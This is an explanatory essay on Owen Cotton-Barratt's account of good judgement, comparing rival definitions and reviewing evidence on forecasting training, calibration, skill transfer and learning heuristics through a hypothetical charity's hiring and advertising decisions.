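# Owen Cotton-Barratt on good judgement and how to build it

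## What Cotton-Barratt means by good judgement

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defines good judgement as mental processes that tend to lead to good decisions. He proposed this definition in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2020, where he also explained what such judgement consists of and how a person can get more of it. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now, and Cotton-Barratt thinks good decision-making is central to that project.

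Cotton-Barratt holds a doctorate in mathematics and formerly worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He now does research consulting on the future of AI, according to *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, his profile at Forethought, a research organisation that publishes his recent articles. Before that he was an academic mathematician and Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to an older profile, also titled *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, on the effective altruism movement's website.

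Cotton-Barratt's post, *"Good judgement" and its components* (2020), began as notes answering a question from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Todd suggested making them public. Cotton-Barratt explained that many people in effective altruism thought of good judgement as a key trait but had no common definition of it. In *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*, Michael Aird (2022) still found people using the term without defining it, and could recall four attempts at a definition. Cotton-Barratt offered his as a personal way of dividing up the subject. He ran no study and cited none, so the definition should be judged by whether it helps people see what they are looking for.

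### Understanding and heuristics

For Cotton-Barratt, judgement has two main ingredients. One is understanding of the world, which lets a person work out how things are now, where they are heading and what different actions would change. Its sub-skills include building models, making well-calibrated estimates and knowing the relevant facts. Much of this understanding can be implicit: a shopkeeper may know that a wet Saturday will be slow without being able to say how she knows. A person can understand one domain well and another badly, though Cotton-Barratt thinks some of the sub-skills carry over.

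Heuristics are rules of thumb about which decisions are good. People usually hold them without putting them into words or fully understanding what makes them work. "Avoid doing sketchy things" is his example of a general one. A narrower one is to put a lot of weight on coding tests when hiring programmers. An employer could reach the same policy through understanding, by learning how and why test scores relate to later performance, but the heuristic lets her adopt it without that knowledge.

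Neither heuristics nor understanding works well alone. Heuristics come from situations people have already faced, so they give little help in picturing a scenario unlike any of those. An employer filling an entirely new kind of post, for example, has no rule for it and must think through what the job will involve. Understanding is limited because nobody can calculate consequences very far. Some decisions are also about the thinking itself, such as whether to build an explicit model or when to stop deliberating, and analysing these raises the question of how much analysis to give them. At some point, in Cotton-Barratt's phrase, "we have to get off the understanding train" and use a heuristic.

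A commenter called ofer argued that people usually need to understand why a heuristic is good before trusting it, because they never see what would have happened if they had ignored it. Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this. He said that if someone has looked hard for the mechanism behind a heuristic and can't find even a plausible one, that counts against it. But he added that most heuristics work at a very small scale and there are far too many of them to investigate, and that even with explicit ones he sometimes trusts the heuristic more than his explanation of it. His example was "avoid doing sketchy things". He has thought about why it works and only partly understands the reasons, but he would have wanted his younger self to follow it before doing any of that thinking.

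He also distinguishes object-level from meta-level judgement. Object-level judgement concerns questions in a particular domain, such as AI, strategy or running an organisation. Meta-level judgement concerns how much weight to give different perspectives on a decision, such as a rule of thumb, a spreadsheet and a friend's advice when they disagree. His own example involves a slightly inaccurate advert. Cotton-Barratt treats meta-level judgement as a kind of judgement with the same two ingredients as any other, though Aird summarised it as a third ingredient. It relies mostly on heuristics, because people rarely calculate how far to trust each source. He values it as a multiplier because a decision-maker who knows whom to believe can use the best object-level judgement available.

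### Rival definitions and one hiring decision

Todd published his own definition three weeks later, in 80,000 Hours' *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* (2020). He wanted a narrower definition than those in dictionaries, because a phrase like "the ability to form valuable opinions and make good decisions" makes judgement important almost by definition. He defined good judgement as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". In practice, he looks for people who focus on the right questions, combine many pieces of weak evidence sensibly, resist common biases and end up well calibrated.

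Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency of being right. Of the claims a calibrated person makes with 80% confidence, four in five turn out true. Cotton-Barratt told Todd that the word confused him, because calibration seemed to him nearly independent of having the right answer more often. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. Another says "60%" on 40 mornings, 24 of them wet, and "10%" on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), does distinguish them. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.15, where lower is better. Todd's fuller list clearly includes more than calibration, so the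 objection applies more to his one-line definition than to his view.

For comparison, Linch Zhang (2020), in *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, divided good judgement into forming good enough models of the world under practical constraints and making good decisions based on them. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2019), in *Thoughts on doing good through non-standard EA career pathways*, had earlier listed four things that people with good judgement do well: they spot the important questions, have good research intuitions (they guess well and notice when evidence misleads), have a sense of how the world works and which plans will succeed, and know when they are out of their depth and whom to ask.

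A hypothetical charity with six staff is thinking of hiring a programmer. One applicant did very well on the coding test but interviewed badly and has a lukewarm reference.

The director might first ask whether the charity needs a programmer at all. Todd and Shlegeris both put finding the right question at the top of their lists, and Zhang counts it as part of having good models. Cotton-Barratt does not name it. His account has room for it, since a rule about where to spend one's thinking time is a heuristic, but a reader who followed the post exactly could assess the applicant very well without asking whether the job needed doing.

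The four definitions mostly agree on how to estimate her likely performance. The director has to combine a test score, an impression and a reference, each of them weak evidence, and discount any part of the interview that only reflected nerves. Todd would want a figure, say a 60% chance that she does well. Shlegeris adds that a director who cannot code should notice this and get an engineer to mark the test. Zhang makes a related point about groups, that it sometimes matters more for the panel to have the right model between them than for any one person to have it.

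Someone then has to decide whether to hire the candidate, and the 60% estimate alone doesn't determine the answer. Todd assigns this step to decision-making, which in his scheme draws on judgement, intelligence and strategy. For example, a probationary period would be good strategy and would make the director's judgement matter less. Zhang includes the choice in judgement but doesn't describe how people make it. Shlegeris mentions deciding whether to hire someone as a use of good judgement, but doesn't separately describe how people choose. Cotton-Barratt does describe this step. The director applies her rule about coding tests and decides how far the test should outweigh her own gut feeling and the referee's. Todd called Cotton-Barratt's notion of judgement "a bit broader than mine", and the difference lies mostly in this last step.

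### Is judgement mostly forecasting?

Two days after Cotton-Barratt's post, Zhang asked the Forum how good judgement differs from skill at forecasting, and his definition was his answer to his own question. The question was fair because the best-known forecasting research group called itself the Good Judgment Project.

The highest-voted answer came from a commenter called weeatquince, who thought forecasting was perhaps 1% of judgement and listed more than thirty other parts. Zhang replied that many of these looked to him like forecasting, since knowing whom to trust, seeing when an analogy holds, correcting for bias and understanding statistics all improve a person's predictions. Another forecaster agreed with him, and weeatquince later conceded having taken "a very very broad view", so the disagreement was partly about which skills count as forecasting.

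A commenter called rorty found a cleaner distinction in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They treat advances in AI as improvements in prediction and ask what is left for the person deciding. Their model has a risky action, whose payoff depends on how the world turns out, and a safe action, whose payoff is fixed. Prediction supplies the probability of each outcome. They use "judgment" to mean the mental effort of working out what each outcome would be worth.

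In the charity's choice, let p be the chance that the applicant does well. Suppose a good hire is worth 10 to the charity, a bad one is worth −20, and keeping the present contractor is worth zero. Hiring then has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than two thirds. If a bad hire is worth −5 instead, the threshold falls to one third. A director who estimates p at 60% should therefore reject the applicant in the first case and hire her in the second. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, go further and assign human judgment to cases where nobody can write down the objective in a form that a machine could use. They also show that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less.

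The other side replies that estimating the payoffs is mostly prediction too. The harm from a bad hire depends on how many months the charity would lose and whether other staff would leave. One reader of Todd's article argued along these lines from consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. If that is true, apart from a person's basic values, choosing well is just predicting the consequences of one's choices. The same reader thought that picking the right question was only the forecaster's habit of breaking a problem into parts, applied one level higher.

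This seems right, but it stretches "forecasting" well beyond the skill that anyone measures, as the reader admitted. Making a decision requires predicting how the chosen option will compare with the best alternative, and no one ever sees how the alternative would have turned out. The charity will find out how its new programmer does, but not how the year would have gone without her. Forecasting tournaments score people on questions whose answers become known, so a good record is direct evidence about one part of judgement and indirect evidence about the rest. Zhang noted that a person could have the world's lowest Brier score "on something useless". Michael St Jules, answering the same question, pointed out that some important beliefs, such as those about consciousness or ethics, are not about future events.

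Todd stands somewhere between the two camps. He calls forecasting very closely related to judgement, grants that it does not cover choosing the question, and still builds most of his advice around it because it has the best evidence behind it. (Whether practice at forecasting improves anything else is a matter for the next section.)

The argument has since moved from individuals to institutions. James Newport, a former Treasury adviser who runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at. People building AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the questions more than they wanted probabilities. Yet he told a reader under the essay that at least 95% of an animal charity's decisions rest on two predictions, what the world will be like and which interventions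 will change it most. The two remarks are consistent if nearly every decision involves prediction and forecasters have been practising on the wrong questions.

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, is more critical in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that effective altruists have spent about $100 million on forecasting, and says he knows of few decisions it has improved. One commenter answered that every grant is already an implicit forecast that the recipient will achieve something, so the forecast may as well be explicit. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute's forecasts had informed AI companies' safety policies and advice to US security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so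 outsiders can check little of this, and he conceded that fitting forecasts to what decision-makers need remains a big challenge. The exchange suggests that an accurate forecast can go a long time without improving a decision, but it doesn't show that forecasters have poor judgement.

### Intelligence, self-control, values and rationality

One reader, Ozzie Gooen, guessed that good judgement correlates heavily with general intelligence, and that people who have it are much the same people hedge funds want as analysts. Cotton-Barratt agreed that intelligence helps a great deal but thought a very intelligent person could still have poor judgement, partly because feedback on decisions is so slow and patchy that many clever people have never had a good signal to learn from. Todd also distinguishes good judgement from intelligence, which he thinks of as something like processing speed. He cites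 the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on rationality, roughly the ability to avoid cognitive biases. Rationality correlates with intelligence at about 0.7, which means the two share about half of their variation (0.7 squared).

On LessWrong, a forum about better reasoning where Cotton-Barratt had also posted the text, a reader proposed self-control as a missing component, because some people see what they ought to do and then do something else. Cotton-Barratt put this under meta-level judgement, since something in the person has to decide between an abstract view of what would be good and a short-term urge. He conceded that a separate word would be useful, and suggested calling self-control a strategy for acting on one's better judgement. The second answer is more natural. A director who knows she should reject a likeable applicant but hires him anyway has weighed the evidence correctly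 and failed to act on it, and a coach would treat that failure differently from an error in weighing the evidence.

The same reader asked who good judgement is meant to be good for. Cotton-Barratt said he mostly meant good for the world at large, but that one could also speak of "prudentially good" judgement, which leaves out whether a person's aims are worth having. Aird, commenting on the original post, warned that people could use good judgement to pursue harmful goals. That is a sensible worry about prudentially good judgement. But in the sense Cotton-Barratt mostly intended, a person who reliably pursues harmful goals does not have good judgement, so anyone trying to recognise it has to look at values as well as skill.

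G Gordon Worley III wondered if good judgement was LessWrong-style rationality under a new name. Cotton-Barratt said he hadn't thought about branding and was mildly embarrassed that he hadn't. To him, "rationality" refers both to the aim of thinking well and to a particular culture with its own reading list. He wanted a name for the aim that implied little about what people should read to achieve it, because plenty of people with many of the elements of good judgement have never heard of LessWrong or effective altruism. Worley would have welcomed a rebranding, since some effective altruists dislike LessWrong enough to ignore ideas they could use. Shlegeris recommends the site's best-known essays as training in judgement. He found them very helpful, though he says many people whose judgement impresses him less are also fans of them.

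## How to improve understanding of the world

Cotton-Barratt recommends four ways to improve understanding of the world: learning foundational facts about important domains, practising building models, practising forecasting, and importing models from other people. He covers these in a few sentences and sets no exercises, so the practical detail and the evidence have to come from other sources. Researchers have tested forecasting training in randomised trials, but the case for the other three rests mostly on correlations and common sense.

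### Learning facts and building models

Cotton-Barratt does not say what makes a fact foundational, but presumably many later estimates depend on it. For the charity director who was thinking of hiring a programmer, examples might be how long programmers usually stay in a job and how often software projects finish late. She can get feedback by guessing each figure before she looks it up. If her guesses are far off, she knew the domain less well than she thought. It is harder to notice when she has learned plenty of facts that never change her estimates.

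Deep knowledge of a subject seems to help less than one might expect. The Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments on world affairs from 2011 to 2015, and each year named its most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters". According to *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), none of them was a subject expert, because the questions covered too many topics for anyone to master. Yet they outperformed US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. But they scored well on crystallised intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge), so broad knowledge may still matter.

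The most useful facts are probably base rates, meaning how often something happens in similar cases. In the project's last season, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had used. Forecasts that used a comparison class were more accurate, but those that used the principles from political science were not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this evidence is only suggestive.

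Building a model means writing down how the parts of a situation produce the result. Suppose the director wants to know if an online booking system is worth building. Staff take 400 bookings a month at six minutes each, which is 40 hours. She guesses that 70% of clients will book online, saving 28 hours, and that staff will spend 4 hours fixing mistakes. The net saving is 24 hours a month, so a system that takes 240 hours to build will save that much time in ten months.

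A year later the director can check each part of her model. If only 40% of clients book online, the saving is 16 hours minus 4, the payback time doubles to twenty months, and she learns that she misjudged her clients, not the software. Someone who had guessed "about ten months" would learn only that the guess was wrong. A model's total can also look right because two errors cancel, which is another reason to check the parts.

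80,000 Hours lists breaking a problem into easier parts among the techniques with some research behind them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a small reason for caution in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They used a language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project for sixty patterns of reasoning, then predicted accuracy from the scores. Causal reasoning predicted slightly lower accuracy, and so did the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of a case instead of from similar cases. Many of these explanations were only a few dozen words long, which leaves little room for a model like the director's. Still, a plausible causal story is clearly not enough to make a forecast accurate.

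### Practising forecasts and scoring them

A person can practise forecasting by writing down the probability that something will happen by a certain date, with a clear test of whether it did, and scoring the forecast afterwards. 80,000 Hours suggests doing this every quarter or year, or joining a public forecasting site such as Metaculus. It also recommends starting with an hour or two of calibration training.

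*Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a typical exercise by the writer Douglas Hubbard. Trainees give a range that they are 90% sure contains the air distance from Los Angeles to New York, or state how confident they are that Napoleon was born on Corsica. They get immediate feedback. If only six of a trainee's ten ranges contain the right figure, the trainee is overconfident. But a trainee could get nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certainly wrong.

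The Brier score is harder to game. Suppose ten events might happen next year and seven do. Forecaster A gives every event a 70% chance. Forecaster B gives a 90% chance to each of the seven that happen and 20% to each of the three that do not.

A's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

B's score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.019.

A is perfectly calibrated and B is not, since everything B called 90% likely happened and nothing B called 20% likely did. B's forecasts are nevertheless far more useful, because they tell the events apart. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the formula that separates these two qualities:

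Brier score = calibration error + variability − resolution

Forecasts with the same stated probability form a group. The calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's fraction and the fraction of all events that happened, here 0.7, averaged the same way. Variability is the fraction of all events that happened times the fraction that didn't, 0.7 × 0.3, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

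| Forecaster | Calibration error | Variability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) treats variability as the score to beat, and A only equals it. In the earlier rain example both forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Here the worse-calibrated one is better by a factor of eleven, which strengthens Cotton-Barratt's objection to Todd's definition. Miscalibration still adds directly to the score, but B can gain at most 0.019 by removing it, whereas A can gain up to 0.21 by learning to tell the events apart. The researcher whose review 80,000 Hours draws on finds it plausible that calibration training mainly reduces miscalibration and domain knowledge mainly improves resolution. If so, A needs the facts and models from the earlier steps.

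Ten questions are too few to judge anyone by. If one of the events B gave a 90% chance had not happened, B's score would have risen from 0.019 to 0.099.

### The training trials

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from experiments the Good Judgment Project ran during its tournaments, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the first season, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to nine groups.

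One third of the groups received no training. Another third took a 45-minute module on probability, which taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The rest took a module on scenarios, which taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Within each kind of training, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and they could see their own scores.

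The researchers added up the squared errors for the event and for its not happening, so on a yes-or-no question their scores are double those in the worked example. These are the first-season averages for forecasts made at different points in a question's life:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
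| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Among people working alone, probability training lowered the score by 6% to 10%. It improved resolution as well as calibration, so the trainees did more than adjust their confidence. Scenario training also helped, though less, and was the closest thing in the trial to practice at building models.

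The project repeated the experiment for three more seasons with new questions and a module that never took more than an hour. Among the 213 to 399 people a season who answered more than 30 questions, those with probability training scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters in the four seasons. 80,000 Hours' figure of "around 10%" is about right for the first two seasons but too high for the last two. 80,000 Hours also says the effect lasted for several years, but the researchers gave the training at the start of each season, so they showed only that a lesson can help for the eight to ten months that follow it.

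The trials provide weaker evidence that practice helps without instruction. People who had taken part in an earlier season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Those who made more forecasts per question did better, but keen people update more often, and each update can use fresh news. Scores also improved during each season, though questions tend to get easier as their deadlines approach.

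Two later analyses of the tournament data raise doubts about the training. Karvetski and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, compared 214 trained with 199 untrained forecasters who were new in the second, third or fourth season. The trained group used more statistics and facts in their reasoning, as the module had taught them, but their accuracy differed from the untrained group's by only 0.01 standard deviations (p = .89). Other researchers reanalysed the first two seasons using statistical models of each forecaster's underlying ability. Once they controlled for outside variables, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

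These results are hard to reconcile. Karvetski and colleagues left out the first season and all returning forecasters, and they call for a properly planned experiment to settle the matter. The season-by-season percentages leave out people who answered few questions, which can distort a randomised comparison if training affects how many questions people attempt. In the first season, trained forecasters did attempt fewer. But the original first-season analysis covered nearly everyone in the experiment and still found a clear benefit. An hour's training therefore seems likely to bring a modest gain, though perhaps not for every group of beginners. All of these results come from a single tournament.

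### Does the skill carry over?

Misha, a commenter on Todd's post, raised a different objection, that training may make people better at forecasting without improving their general judgement. Psychologists say a skill transfers when it carries over to other tasks, and they call the transfer "near" if the tasks are similar and "far" if they are not. Misha had looked through the literature and concluded that far transfer is "rare if not null", though one review, on learning to program, found otherwise.

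Todd replied that he expected some transfer but had less evidence for it than he would like. He mainly argued that his case didn't depend on far transfer, because forecasting is part of judgement and people get better at the skills they practise. His reply is more cautious than his article for 80,000 Hours, where he writes that people who improve at forecasting are likely to improve their general judgement too.

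The evidence supports what Misha says about far transfer. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports on research by Sala and Gobet into whether chess lessons, music lessons or working memory exercises make children better at other things. The studies they reviewed showed small to moderate gains overall, but better studies found smaller gains, and the best found little or none. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training*, a review article, describes near transfer as uncontested and far transfer as still hotly debated.

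Forecasting training differs from chess lessons, however, because it teaches methods that apply to almost any uncertain question. A single verdict on far transfer may not mean much anyway. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) argues that tasks can differ along nine dimensions, and that lumping them together compares "apples and oranges". Some earlier studies found that statistics courses improved students' reasoning about probability, although these studies often didn't assign students at random.

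Todd's reply only partly resolves the problem. In a tournament, people practise forecasting coups and elections by answering questions someone else has written and entering a number. The director has to forecast how her own applicant will do, and nobody prompts her to look for comparable cases. So even if forecasting is a component of judgement, the skill still has to carry over from one kind of forecasting to another. The trials show that general lessons helped people with a wide range of new political questions, but they did not test whether the same people made better decisions at work.

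Mellers, Baker and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a series of unfamiliar problems. In one, participants had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer, given that 1% of the women screened have it and the test comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The answer is about 8%, because healthy women so outnumber those with cancer that they account for most of the positive results. Of the superforecasters, 40% got it right, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. Across all the tasks, superforecasters came first or tied for first.

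This gives Todd only limited support, because the researchers chose the superforecasters, who were also more intelligent and open-minded than average, for their accuracy. They may have been good at such problems before they began forecasting. The correlations between the different skills were also modest, averaging 0.20. On present evidence, people who practise forecasting can expect to get somewhat better at putting probabilities on similar questions, but they can't count on wider improvement.

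### Importing other people's models

The last step is to borrow a model from someone who already has one. Cotton-Barratt warns that the borrower may not know how far to trust it. But he adds that some uses need no trust at all, because a model can give "clues about where to look" when building one's own. (Whether to adopt another person's conclusion outright is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

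For example, a software salesman might tell the director that booking systems fail at charities whose clients are mostly over 70. He may be mistaken, or he may want to sell her something else. She can still spend an afternoon ringing ten of her older clients to ask if they would book online. If most of them would, she can drop his theory. If they wouldn't, she should lower the 70% in her own model, based on what the clients told her.

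One reader of the post pointed out a weakness in this approach. In a board game, he had offered an opponent "helpful" clues to draw attention away from what mattered. A person can borrow a model without believing it, but considering it still takes attention, so the salesman's talk about age may keep the director from asking about the annual fee. She can protect herself a little by listing her own considerations first and by asking someone with different interests what the salesman left out.

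She should also be wary of judging a model by how well its owner explains it. Karvetski and colleagues found that human readers' ratings of forecasters' explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the individual forecast. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length, which had essentially nothing to do with accuracy. Averaging the ratings over many explanations by the same forecaster raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.40. One impressive memo is therefore weak evidence that its author's model is right, and a long run of good ones is considerably stronger evidence.

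The first-season trial offers some indirect evidence that it helps to know other people's reasons as well as their forecasts. Among untrained forecasters in the last week of a question, those working alone scored 0.31, those who could see only the spread of other people's forecasts scored 0.30, and those in teams, who could exchange news and arguments, scored 0.22. Team members also encouraged one another and had extra coaching in how to work together, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from borrowing each other's models.

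## How to learn heuristics and weigh conflicting advice

A person can learn someone else's model by reading about it, but Cotton-Barratt thinks heuristics are hard to learn from writing. He recommends learning them from one's own experience and from people with good judgement. These heuristics and advisers will eventually disagree, and the learner must then decide how much weight to give each.

### Two routes to a heuristic

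Learning from experience begins with noticing what worked well or badly. This may suggest a rule, consciously or not. Cotton-Barratt would treat that rule as a hypothesis to test further. Suppose the charity director's two best employees both asked a lot of questions at interview. She might form the rule "prefer applicants who ask questions". To test it, she could note how many questions each new employee asked at interview and check a year later how they are all doing, including those who asked few.

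Learning from other people is quicker, because the director can pick up in an afternoon what took a colleague years to find out. But Cotton-Barratt warns that a rule can keep spreading after the conditions that made it useful have changed. "Only hire programmers who can come into the office" made sense when the charity kept its records on a computer in the office cupboard. A manager who learned the rule without the reason may still enforce it years after the records moved online. This would happen less if people based every rule on their own experience or on cases they had heard about directly, but they would lose much of the time that copying saves. He leaves this trade-off open. An easy improvement is to pass on the story behind a rule along with the rule itself, so that the next person can see when it no longer applies.

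He thinks writing is a poor way to teach heuristics because a lot depends on where a rule applies and how much weight it deserves. Someone who reads "Put a lot of weight on the coding tests" can't tell how much is a lot, or whether the rule holds for a person who will mostly supervise contractors. He therefore suggests watching people with good judgement and asking them about decisions that seem surprising. The director would learn little from asking about a decision she would have made herself, since her own rules already lead to it. He also suggests getting feedback on one's own decisions from someone who knows the circumstances well enough to apply their own heuristics.

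Research on nurses supports the advice about asking questions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers then asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they used, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and developed a teaching programme based on the findings. So writing can teach more than Cotton-Barratt suggests, provided someone has first carefully questioned the experts.

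The ShadowBox training method turns this into an exercise. Neil Hintze, a New York fire battalion chief, conceived it in 2008 and developed it with Klein. According to *Into the light*, learners work through a scenario, choose an option at each decision point and justify it, then see how experts reasoned at the same points and reflect on the differences. *Macrocognition* adds that a supervisor can replace the expert panel. The charity director could do something similar by ranking five old job applications and comparing her ranking and reasons with an engineer's.

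### Must one know why a rule works?

The commenter ofer argued that people usually need to understand why a heuristic is good. After Cotton-Barratt replied, ofer narrowed this claim to explicit heuristics, saying that evolution may have produced some implicit ones that serve people well even though nobody can explain them.

Cotton-Barratt then also conceded that people who adopt an explicit rule from elsewhere should usually understand why it works, but he made an exception for those who trust its source enough. People can also test a new rule by watching how it performs in different situations before giving it any weight. He thinks a lot of distilled advice is best used this way. He doubted that rules divide neatly into explicit and implicit, because reflecting on an implicit rule often makes it partly explicit.

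Little disagreement remains after this, with one important exception. A rule's origin is a reason to trust it only if the person who formed the rule was in a position to learn something true.

### When experience teaches the right lesson

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when expert intuition is likely to be right, since Klein had spent his career studying it, beginning with fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his showing how intuition fails. They ended up agreeing on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein think fires and sick infants meet the first condition, but the prices of individual shares and long-range political events do not.

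In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. A director could make a milder version of this mistake by giving more help to the recruits she had liked at interview and then taking their success as proof that she could spot talent.

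Hiring is a poor place to learn from experience anyway. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that listed personnel selectors, along with stockbrokers and court judges, among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. One difficulty is the small number of cases, since a small charity may take a decade to make ten hires. Suppose that half of the charity's hires normally turn out well and a certain rule would raise this to 60%. Over ten hires, the rule has a 37% chance of producing five successes or fewer, and so looking useless, while a rule with no effect has a 38% chance of producing six or more, and so looking good.

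Feeling sure is no help either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. That feeling did not fade even when statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Professionals can also be expert at some tasks in their field but not others. For example, an auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

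MaxRa, a reader of Cotton-Barratt's post, suggested that people develop good judgement almost automatically where they get feedback and have something at stake, as when choosing a meal. Having a stake may help. Klein's experts seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes put them in personal danger. But plenty of investors risk their own money without learning to pick shares, so having a stake can't replace a predictable environment.

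### One-off strategic decisions

Cotton-Barratt calls strategic questions particularly tricky and important, and they fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions badly. A charity may merge with another only once, and nobody will know for years whether the merger was wise. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with both psychologists, Klein said that such choices have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, as long as they then examine them. Kahneman trusted intuition less on problems that are unique or nearly so, and would delay it until the homework is done.

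They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for pilots but not for ambiguous situations, because it takes expertise to tell whether the condition for a rule has been met. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's complaint about written heuristics. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in uncertain situations, since a list can curb overconfidence even when it can't supply the answer. His list would check the process, for example whether the information comes from several sources or one source repeated.

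Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, Klein's technique for finding flaws in a plan. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman guesses that a premortem rarely stops a plan but often improves it.

People trying to build judgement can most reasonably trust experience about the parts of a strategic decision that recur. The director has never merged two charities, but she has often seen how long it takes to move staff to new software. She can also test procedural rules, such as asking for written opinions before a meeting, far more often than rules about mergers, though the effects of procedural rules are hard to see in any one case.

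Kahneman also raised a problem with learning from other people. He told McKinsey that organisations tend to promote lucky risk-takers, who look wise in hindsight. If a hundred people each make five even bets, about three of them will win all five. A newcomer looking for good judgement to learn from could easily choose one of those three. The quality of a person's reasons, and how many chances they had to be wrong, are better guides to their judgement than a few famous successes.

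### Six views of one advert

Cotton-Barratt illustrates meta-level judgement with the example of someone deciding whether to publish an advert. The advert would make a good impression and bring in users, but it contains a minor inaccuracy, and avoiding it would make the wording much more awkward. She has six perspectives on the choice: two heuristics ("don't lie" and "have snappy adverts"), her gut prediction of what will happen, an explicit model in a spreadsheet, advice from her partner, and advice from a professional marketer.

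Cotton-Barratt thinks each perspective has something legitimate to contribute. The advertiser decides by weighing them, and sometimes lets a single one dominate. He does not say what she should do.

Invented numbers show how the weighing might go. Suppose the inaccurate advert would bring 1,000 sign-ups and the accurate one 900, and that the charge of dishonesty would cost 4,000 sign-ups if someone exposed the error. If p is the chance of exposure, the inaccurate advert wins only if

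1,000 − 4,000p > 900, so p < 2.5%.

If the advertiser enters 1% in the spreadsheet, the inaccurate advert comes out 60 sign-ups ahead, but if she enters 5%, the accurate one comes out 100 ahead. She would need to see hundreds of adverts to learn which figure is closer. The 4,000 is also a guess, and changing it to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 1%.

When a spreadsheet rests on such a guess, "don't lie" deserves more weight, because the rule reflects far more experience of small deceptions than one advertiser has. The spreadsheet also counts only sign-ups and leaves out any wrong done to the people the advert misleads. If exposure would lose just 200 sign-ups, the threshold would be 50% and the commercial case for the inaccurate advert would be fairly secure. The argument for honesty would then have to rest mostly on the wrong done to those people.

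The marketer's views deserve more weight on some parts of the question than on others. Marketers see sign-up figures all the time, so this one may well be right about the 1,000 and the 900. But few marketers see many adverts exposed, so the marketer's confidence about p should count for much less.

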